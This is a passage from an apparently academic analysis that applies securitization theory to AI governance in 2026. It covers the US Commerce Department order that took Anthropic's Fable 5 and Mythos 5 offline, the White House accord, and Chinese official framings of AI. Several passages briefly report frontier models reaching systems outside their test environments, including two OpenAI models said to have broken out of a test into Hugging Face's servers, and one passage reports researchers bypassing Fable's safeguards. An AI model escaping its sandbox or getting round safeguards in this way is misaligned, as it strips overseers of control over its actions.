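*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that Anthropic supplied the case against itself. AI companies had spent years comparing frontier AI to nuclear weapons and asking for controls on its spread, with themselves as the responsible stewards. If the comparison holds, an elected government has a better claim to control the technology than a company does. The think tank says Washington was using "that very logic" against Anthropic.

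This is persuasive as an argument about what follows from such warnings. Anthropic had asked officials in 2025 to treat AI as a critical national asset, and a government that agrees may well ask why a private firm is setting the terms. Aschenbrenner had similarly concluded that no chief executive should command superintelligence.

It has much less support as an account of what officials did in 2026. The government's record does include Amodei's January essay on the dangers of AI and an interview he gave to *The New York Times*. But in the passages that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes, Michael complained about the contract limits, the supposed approval role, an Anthropic executive's question about one operation, and the company's conduct in the press. He did not argue there that Claude was too powerful for a company to control. He used Amodei's public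 statements as evidence of a bad attitude and did not adopt their reasoning.

Other official statements weigh against the nuclear comparison. In his January memorandum, Hegseth dismissed "utopian idealism" about responsible AI and accepted imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it". A government that believed the technology was like a bomb would want to take control of it, not remove it from its computers. The threat to use the Defense Production Act fits the think tank's theory better, since the law would have forced Anthropic to hand over what Hegseth wanted. But Hegseth had praised Claude as a useful tool, and governments have used that law to obtain ordinary goods.

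The government's case did match one of Anthropic's own technical warnings, that models can behave in ways their makers did not intend. That risk was part of Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and called Claude a "black box". At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao also raised the unpredictability of such systems, according to Bloomberg Government. Anthropic treated this weakness as a reason to limit military use of the model, while the Pentagon treated it as a reason to distrust the supplier. There is no sign that Michael got the idea from Anthropic, and the opacity of large AI models is common knowledge among people who work with them.

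## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting how the armed forces could use its models, but the Commerce Department acted in June 2026 because it worried that foreigners could do too much with them. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade the company to give any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable did not return until July 1. Lutnick's order, sent as a private letter, was the first time the American government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that made developers' cooperation voluntary.

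### The voluntary framework

Trump's order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about cyber defence. He told agencies to protect their own networks and the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where officials, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could find software flaws and distribute fixes. A shorter part deals with new models. Officials had sixty days to design classified tests of a model's cyber skills and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it.

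A developer may ask whether its model is covered. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Trump specified that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* that he said America was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reported that officials had already briefed AI companies on the text. Rivalry with China can be used to argue against state control of AI as well as for it. The NSCAI had cited it as a reason for the government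 to do more about AI, while Trump cited it as a reason to hesitate over a voluntary measure.

Lawyers and policy researchers doubted that the framework would stay entirely voluntary, or that outsiders could judge how it worked. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warned that it could become a basis for more oversight. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, mostly welcomed the order but noted that officials had not explained what would make a model "covered". They also included a colleague's complaint that independent testers had no apparent role in the classified tests. In September, a coalition of advocates urged Trump in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to publish the framework, which officials were running confidentially.

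### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, on June 9, with safeguards meant to stop people from using its hacking capabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company, the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

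Security officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about fifty more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

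The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did, and also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

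Anthropic disputed the danger. It said that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, that other public models could find them too, and that no developer could yet build safeguards that were impossible to bypass. It argued that applying this standard to every company would essentially stop new frontier releases. The administration did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

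In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation (S&P Global, 2026). One day is little time to do an evaluation from scratch. But the NSA had wanted controls before Jassy spoke to anyone, so the call may have affected the timing more than the decision.

### How one letter restricted a model

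Most export controls are public rules that apply to everyone who sells a listed item. The Commerce Department can also send an "is-informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific buyers in China, and that public restrictions often follow. Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners worldwide.

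He cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

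The rule on deemed exports then turned a ban on foreign access into a complete shutdown. Under this rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States has exported it. Giving a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office access to the models would therefore count as an export. Lutnick's letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), covered "any 'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic might have been able to block customers abroad, but it had no way to check the nationality of everyone who used Fable in the United States.

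Lawyers raised several doubts about whether the department could do this:

- The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and Lutnick did not say which items Fable and Mythos were needed for.
- Customers use these models over the internet and never receive a copy. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, the department held that remote access to software is not an export.
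- The power over military intelligence users is tied to named countries, but Lutnick applied it to people from every country.
- Some courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, so the order might violate the First Amendment.

The second doubt seems the most serious, because companies had relied on those opinions for years. A bill in Congress would also give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. One way around the problem would be to treat the model's answers as the export, since users receive them. But an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick's letter was about the models and did not mention individual answers.

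Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Mayer Brown also thought public reports of the models' hacking abilities were evidence for the risk of misuse by foreign intelligence services. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the case was still pending when Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30.

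### Objections at home

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). One of the Republicans, Jay Obernolte, had sponsored the bill to establish the American testing centre in law. The members asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them against the same standard, and who could restore access. They also asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires it to do before controlling an emerging technology.

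Kessler gave a partial answer in July, when he said an is-informed letter did not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that applied equally to everyone. Republicans also had doubts. Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement.

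More than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Some of them objected because defenders had been using the models to find and repair flaws. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals "don't care whether they're allowed to export something". He said he had used a weaker Claude model to stage a complete ransomware attack on a test machine. If weaker models can already do this, banning the strongest ones protects less than it seems to, though it may still slow attackers who need rare and difficult flaws.

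### Allies and RUSI's three consequences

Allied governments and companies had been asking for access to Mythos since April, and some had built it into their defences. The sudden loss "stunted" their cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

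RUSI treats the June order and the letter together as the securitization of access to frontier AI. By this it means that the question of who may use a model has moved from open politics into national security, where a few people decide it on terms others cannot see. It expects this to lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

Fragmentation means each developer sets its own access levels and governments add more, without shared definitions. Some security researchers do not know what kind of access they have been given. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" for outside testers but does not define the term. RUSI expects testers to need deeper access as models improve, partly to find weaknesses like the one alleged in Fable. Much of this confusion existed before the June letter, which made it worse by adding a restriction with no published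 criteria.

The second consequence, exclusion, has the clearest evidence, because allied users lost both models overnight. RUSI expects more countries to build their own models or adopt open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a British group that includes the arms maker BAE Systems has announced a "fully sovereign" model. Several such projects began before June, so the letter strengthened an existing trend. It could also defeat its own purpose, because American officials cannot switch off an open-weight model that people abroad have downloaded or see how they use it.

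RUSI uses "capture" to mean that governments can shape what each company sells by pressuring it separately. There was some sign of this on June 26, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had received no such letter, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

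RUSI also worries that attention to a few closed models distracts from ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords, phishing and unchecked software suppliers. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The group used a commercially available model and its own tools, so limiting access to the newest model would not have been enough to stop it.

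### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington within two days. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts considered impossible. By June 16 the talks had stalled. Two days later, according to Politico, the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging how serious any future bypass is.

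Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 he let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, because he had decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. His second letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

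- detect and address security risks in the models proactively
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity

The first promise is close to what Anthropic said it was already doing, which was monitoring Fable for attacks and keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. The second goes further because it covers models that did not yet exist. None of the three promises is an unbreakable safeguard, so the administration seems to have settled for a continuing role in Anthropic's releases. Anthropic may also have made technical changes that neither side described. Either way, the two sides were able to negotiate over a flaw that had justified a worldwide ban.

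Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), interpreted the settlement as a pause in the conflict. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June 2 order. Trump had disclaimed mandatory licensing in that order, and Lutnick, who acted under other laws, did not strictly contradict him. But Kessler is in charge of export controls, and his answer makes the framework less voluntary.

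### An order without an audience

The Copenhagen School's model is hard to apply to this case because nobody tried to persuade the public. Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic by stating it, just as saying "I do" at a wedding marries the speaker in Austin's example. But the 1998 version of the theory also requires an audience, and it isn't obvious who that was.

The audience may have been a handful of officials and one company. On this reading, the NSA and Jassy brought the warning, Bessent and Lutnick accepted it, and Lutnick's signature was the formal support. Wæver's account of 1989 allows for an audience of insiders. But almost any government decision would pass this test, because someone has usually persuaded the official who signs it. Once a measure existed, a securitization could then never fail for lack of an audience. Anthropic also fits the role badly because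 it gave no moral support. It obeyed under threat of prosecution and said publicly that the order was wrong.

People may also have accepted the threat earlier. Anthropic itself had withheld Mythos from general release in April. Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluate their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Trump's order of June 2 started from the same concern. By June 12, Lutnick had little need to argue that such models could be dangerous.

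The second reading explains more because it accounts for both the speed of the decision and the kind of criticism that followed. Few critics denied that a model with Mythos's skills could do harm. They objected to the thin evidence about this particular flaw, the secrecy and the breadth of the ban. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Before June 12, companies and officials had accepted that there was a threat and had accepted a set of voluntary measures, but there is no sign that they had accepted a ban on foreign users.

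The letter therefore reaches the fourth step of the scale, extraordinary measures, with only partial acceptance. Lutnick used licences, as the chip controls of 2022 had, but he applied them secretly to one company and against the department's own published opinions. By the Copenhagen School's definition, the extraordinary measure came before the securitization, if there ever was one. CIA director John Ratcliffe made the strongest public claim about the threat on June 30, when he compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department cleared Fable to return to customers worldwide the same day.

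Just Security suggests a cause that securitization theory tends to miss, which is the lack of general rules for AI. The administration had opposed such rules and had announced that it would rescind Biden's AI export rule, saying the rule would stifle innovation. When officials decided that a released model was dangerous, a one-off private directive may have been the only tool they had. The Copenhagen School describes leaders who claim an emergency to escape the ordinary rules, but hardly any such rules existed in this case. Kessler still told the committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although he also expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases.

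### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models had reached systems outside their test environments. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control. Developers monitor their models for dangerous skills and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

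The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

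Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the accord's name comes from another order Trump signed that day, which makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. Aschenbrenner had used the word for systems far smarter than any person. As a label for all AI, it does not describe a threat and sounds more like praise. It also leaves officials without a separate word for the systems that worried Aschenbrenner and others.

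The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold the first board reviews by the same date. The pledges are still voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries in cryptography did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

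Parts of this look like desecuritization. The accord names no enemy and declares no emergency, and the companies signed it in public. Outside audits and board committees are normal for companies. Auditors will report to the companies' boards, so the accord itself gives the state little new information and no power to stop a release. The accord is a calmer way to deal with a dangerous model than a 90-minute ultimatum.

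But desecuritization means a return to ordinary political bargaining, and most of its usual participants were absent. Congress did not vote on the accord, and nobody outside the companies can enforce it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic. The government can still preview models under the June framework, and Lutnick can send another letter. The result is roughly what Aradau described, with experts managing the issue out of public view.

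The accord is therefore better described as closer state involvement without a law. It belongs on the third step at most, since the companies agreed to it through open channels and could in principle withdraw. It is uncertain how freely they could do so while the threat of export controls remains. The signers left open the possibility of later "laws or regulations". A statute that set public criteria for blocking a model and let its developer appeal would be much closer to ordinary politics. Anthropic had asked for something similar on the night it took Fable offline.

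## How China's party-state frames AI as a security matter

The American order that took two AI models offline had no obvious audience, even though the United States has elections and independent courts. China is a harder test for securitization theory. The Communist Party directs the government, the courts and the main newspapers. Its leaders can restrict a technology without winning a public vote, so it isn't clear why they would try to persuade anyone that AI is dangerous.

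### Security claims without elections

Wilkinson (2007), in *The Copenhagen School on Tour in Kyrgyzstan*, doubted that securitization theory was ready for use outside the West. She studied the overthrow of Kyrgyzstan's government in March 2005 and argued that Copenhagen School scholars wrongly assumed that European ideas of state and society apply everywhere. She called this assumption the "Westphalian straitjacket", after the European peace treaties of 1648 that many scholars treat as the origin of the sovereign state. She also argued that these scholars focused so heavily on speech that they left out physical action, such as a crowd storming a government building, which can change a country's politics without anyone making a speech about survival.

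The audience may be the most Western part of the model. Mona Kanwal Sheikh suggests in DIIS's *Taking securitization theory beyond its power-critique* that the concept reflects the strong demand for accountability in Western European politics. Rita Floyd has proposed dropping the idea of an audience that approves the measure. China would then fit the theory easily, but researchers could no longer tell whether people believed in the threat or merely obeyed orders.

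Vuori (2008), in *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation*, kept the audience and used Chinese examples to show that the theory can cover undemocratic governments. Even a dictator depends on people who carry out orders, and force alone is an expensive way to keep them loyal. Vuori separated five uses of a security claim:

- to put an issue on the leaders' agenda
- to justify something that leaders want to do next
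- to deter opponents by formally declaring a threat
- to control people by requiring them to obey
- to justify something that the state has already done

The original theory mostly describes leaders justifying what they want to do next. In his speech to army commanders on June 9, 1989, Deng Xiaoping instead justified what the army had already done, which was to crush the protests in Beijing.

Vuori's list makes the theory more useful for studying China but also easier to satisfy, since almost any official remark about danger will fit one of the five uses. Analysts still need to ask who was supposed to accept the claim and what that audience could have withheld.

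### Whose cooperation the party needs

The most powerful audience is the party elite. Its members debate in private, so outsiders usually have to infer from the government's later actions what they accepted. Below them, ministries have different jobs and can disagree about a threat. The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, wants AI to increase growth, while the internet regulator worries about the content of chatbots' answers.

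Local governments do much of the practical work, and they can respond to a warning from Beijing by committing money and staff or only by putting up slogans. In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu (2025) finds that authority over AI is more centralized in China than in the United States, but that Chinese local governments have still played a pivotal role in carrying out and experimenting with policies.

Companies also have some influence. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) argue that the state works with its AI industry more collaboratively, at both central and local levels, than the common picture of simple command suggests. The 2023 rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) support this account. The draft required developers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large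 model could do. The final version asked them to take effective steps to improve that data.

Citizens cannot vote the party out, but they can protest, evade censorship or lose faith in its promises. Zeng (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance*, names economic growth, social stability and ideology as major sources of the regime's legitimacy, and calls China's AI plan a gamble on all three. The leadership would have a political problem if it promised prosperity from AI and the technology caused unemployment instead.

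China's top leaders can get formal support more easily than effort. The national legislature can be expected to pass the laws they want, but it cannot make local officials care about them. Budgets, projects and compliance are therefore better evidence of acceptance than votes. They still don't prove belief, because an official may build an AI park to win promotion and a company may comply out of fear.

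### What security language mobilizes

*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) examines how Chinese officials talk about AI and concludes that the central government was securitizing it to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. On this account, leaders use security language mainly to get people to work harder towards a national goal, rather than to get permission to break a rule.

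Zeng gives three reasons why security language appeals to China's central leadership. China has a historical anxiety about technology, since its schools teach that the country fell behind the industrial powers in the nineteenth century and was invaded as a result. The party also wants to protect its own rule, and competition with other great powers adds to both concerns.

Local officials and companies have their own reasons to repeat the language. Beijing's AI plans are vague enough to cover many kinds of project, and a city that presents its data centre as a contribution to national strength probably has a better claim to central support. Officials and companies also face pressure. Bartley (2025) argues that Beijing is asserting more direct control over AI, and that local governments and private firms have to align with national security goals.

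Zeng relies on official discourse, which is better evidence of what the central government wanted people to accept than of whether they accepted it. Local governments would want AI companies for the jobs and tax revenue even if they did not accept the security framing. A better test would be how they responded to a security demand that went against their interests, such as an instruction to use slower Chinese chips when faster foreign ones were available.

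Zeng also warned that securitization could turn China inward and seriously damage its AI industry. The popularity of its models has not suffered. *中国给AI装上"安全阀"* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), cites research by MIT and Hugging Face in which Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of global downloads over a year, ahead of 15.8% for American ones. Downloads don't measure the whole industry, but these figures suggest that China has not cut itself off.

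In *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), Zeng argues that ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders anxious about losing the technological competition and about threats to ideology and the regime. These worries pull policy in different directions, because checking what chatbots might say delays their release. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and services able to influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

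*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a balance between control and growth that has shifted in cycles since 2017, depending on how leaders see China's technological position and economy. On this account, security is one of two competing aims, which falls short of Wæver's strict standard for securitization.

### Anquan and the holistic concept of security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. It appears in both "food safety" and "national security", and the usual phrase for "AI safety" also means "AI security". Readers can often tell the meaning from the context, but a translator has to choose, and "security" can make a testing standard sound like a defence policy. The British AI Safety Institute's change of name to the AI Security Institute in 2025 is hard to express in Chinese.

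The party also defines security very broadly. When Xi Jinping introduced the "holistic national security concept" in April 2014, he listed eleven fields, including territory, the armed forces, culture, the environment and technology. Officials have since added others, including AI. Political security, which in practice means the party's hold on power, is the foundation. A foreign attack, a chatbot that criticizes the party and a faulty industrial robot can all be matters of *anquan*, although only some of them threaten anyone's survival.

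*Towards a global security studies* (Nyman, 2023) takes China as an alternative starting point for studying security, because the concept has always carried the history and culture of the people using it. This is a good reason not to treat the party's usage as a mistake. But under that usage, an official who calls AI a security matter may only be putting it in the right administrative category.

Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, call the whole period of Chinese science policy since 2012 "comprehensive securitization". That label is almost a contradiction in the Copenhagen School's terms, because a practice that has lasted more than a decade is normal politics. The Paris School's account of security as daily work fits this period better.

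### Guo and Zhang's map of three vocabularies

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official AI texts from 2023 to 2025 to find out why the European Union, the United States and China all talk about safety and risk but write such different rules. They argue that each government means something different by AI. The EU sees it as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make more reliable, and China as a part of society's infrastructure that the state has to keep stable.

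They reached this answer by studying which words appear near each other. A computer turned each set of texts into a sequence of terms, treating a phrase such as "high risk" as one term. It then moved a window fifteen terms wide along the sequence and recorded which terms shared a window. The strength of the association between two terms, x and y, is

log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x,y)

where P is the proportion of windows containing a term or a pair. The score is 0 if the terms meet as often as chance would predict and 1 if they only ever appear together. The computer linked terms with positive scores, and it also kept some links between very common words that this measure tends to penalize.

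Each of the resulting networks has fifty terms. A term's degree centrality is the share of the other forty-nine terms it is linked to, so 0.286 means fourteen links. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected terms, and Guo and Zhang use it to identify the mechanisms through which a government acts.

| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest degree centrality** | "high_risk", 0.367 | "risk", 0.388 | *anquan*, 0.286 |
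| **Degree centrality of "safety"** | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 (*anquan*) |
| **Highest eigenvector centrality** | "conformity_assessment", 0.455 | "education", 0.437 | "generation/synthesis", 0.484 |
| **Strongest association with "safety"** | "health", 0.517 | "robustness", 0.383 | "stability", 0.242 |

The European result is the most convincing. The EU's AI Act works much like a product safety law, and "health" appears eighty-three times in the European texts, so the word's association with safety is unlikely to be a coincidence.

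The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly fifteen overlapping windows, the number that a single mention normally falls into, so each word seems to have occurred only once. This is very little support for the claim that American officials think of safety as an engineering property. "Stability" appears in 135 windows of the Chinese texts, or about nine mentions, and its score is only slightly above the 0.226 for "evaluation/testing".

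Guo and Zhang call *anquan* a "super-node" that joins technical matters to political ones. But it has only as many links as "safety" has in the other two networks, and it ranks first in China because the other Chinese terms have fewer links. Their own figures for betweenness, which measures how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, also count against the claim that *anquan* joins the two areas. It scores 0.051, compared with 0.298 for "R&D" and 0.286 for "algorithm".

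Guo and Zhang conclude that China dissolves the distinction between technical safety and national security, but their method had already merged the two, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. In the English texts, "safety" and "security" are separate terms, with fourteen and twelve links. Merging them would produce a term with at least as many links as *anquan*, and probably more. A fairer comparison would have a reader sort each use of *anquan* by its meaning, or merge the English words as well.

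The choice of documents also affects the answer. Guo and Zhang name only a few, including the AI Act (a binding law), Biden's 2023 executive order (a set of instructions to agencies) and China's Global AI Governance Initiative (a diplomatic proposal). Prominent Chinese terms such as "generation/synthesis", "identifier", "add" and "service provider" seem to come from China's 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content. If those rules are in the sample, they could explain why content seems so central to Chinese policy.

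The fifty American terms include nothing about China, chips or the armed forces. Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 falls within the study's period, and a sample built around it would have made the United States look far less like a country that leaves AI to the market. The study therefore compares how the three governments regulate AI at home and is not a good guide to how they treat it as a security matter. When Washington restricts exports of advanced chips and Beijing objects, both are talking about the same chips. This counts against Guo and Zhang's argument that rivalry over a single asset cannot explain the governments' differences because they are not governing the same object.

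### The planning agency's promise

On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the planning agency, promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Wang also wanted developers and operators to disclose risks, incidents and software flaws, 凤凰网 reports. Companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes" for trying things out under looser rules, and the government would monitor AI's effect on jobs and provide social protection for affected workers.

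In this statement, the threat is faulty or uncontrolled technology. Wang referred to AI safety incidents around the world and said no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone, according to Sina Finance (2026). Wang did not name an enemy or ask for emergency powers. Wang was speaking at a press conference about new sources of economic growth, and the measures fit a risk-based framing.

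The same agency had already promised on July 31 to speed up the AI law, as IT之家 (2026) reported. In November China still had no dedicated national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Officials who believed survival was at stake would probably have moved faster, though they can regulate AI by other means while they wait.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

Qing Yuan made a much stronger claim on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. The referent object is humanity, as in the appeals by Western and Chinese scientists.

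The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay in which Qing Yuan also discusses fake recordings of politicians, attacks on water and electricity systems, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. Disorder at home is a minor theme that appears mostly in a passage about false content that stirs up public opinion in several countries at once.

The essay also presents a rival, but as an obstacle to cooperation. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations, which plainly refers above all to the United States. Qing Yuan calls these countries' treatment of AI 泛安全化, or "over-securitization", a term that contains 安全化, the standard Chinese translation of the Copenhagen School's "securitization". The term criticizes excessive security claims made on behalf of nations, although the essay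 itself makes a security claim on behalf of humanity.

Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026), a commentary published on the journal's website in July, had assigned more blame. Two OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers, which Zhong compared to an exam candidate leaving the room to search the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong blamed America's market-led policy for neglecting safety and criticized Europe for regulating too strictly, but insisted that AI development should continue. Both texts contain the same sentence opposing the overuse of national security in AI, so it is probably an official formula.

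Qing Yuan proposes measures that are mild compared with the danger. They include laws, technical monitoring, early warnings, an emergency response system and red lines that keep AI under human control. But Qing Yuan also wants to leave room for industrial experiments and let each country choose its own form of regulation. International cooperation would start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may be a sensible way to build trust between hostile governments, but none of these projects would stop a model from escaping its developers' control.

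It is uncertain how much authority the warning has. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, and adds that some people may read it as the journal's own view. On November 27 the website repeated the warning in a short explainer that left out the passage about export controls. The editors were evidently comfortable with the claim, but repeating it does not make it a Politburo decision.

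In Vuori's terms, the essay is best understood as an attempt to put an issue on the agenda, with party officials as its main audience. It reaches partial acceptance at most on the four-step scale, because some insiders accept the danger but no measure has followed. The older fear of disorder is expressed in weaker language but has led to much firmer results, namely the assessments and registration that chatbots have faced since 2023. Those rules reach the third step. They are strict, but a state that already censored the internet could adopt them without departing from its normal practice.

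Three days after the essay appeared, Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. As jacquesthibs notes, China's own account of the meeting is short and adds little, so it is hard to tell what Xi accepted.

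## What acceptance a crisis would need

Outsiders may never learn what Xi Jinping accepted in Shenzhen, but China is an extreme case of a general problem. The Copenhagen School holds that a security claim succeeds only if its audience accepts it, yet its founders said little about who belongs to the audience or how to tell whether it has agreed. In the United States, whose acceptance is needed depends on the measure. A few officials can restrict an AI model within hours, but taking over the company that built it would probably need an act of Congress, however frightened the public was.

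### The theory's weakest term

According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Wæver himself has acknowledged that "audience" needs "a better definition and probably differentiation". In 2005, before Roe applied the distinction to Iraq, Thierry Balzacq separated moral from formal support, but he did not explain how to find the people whose support counts.

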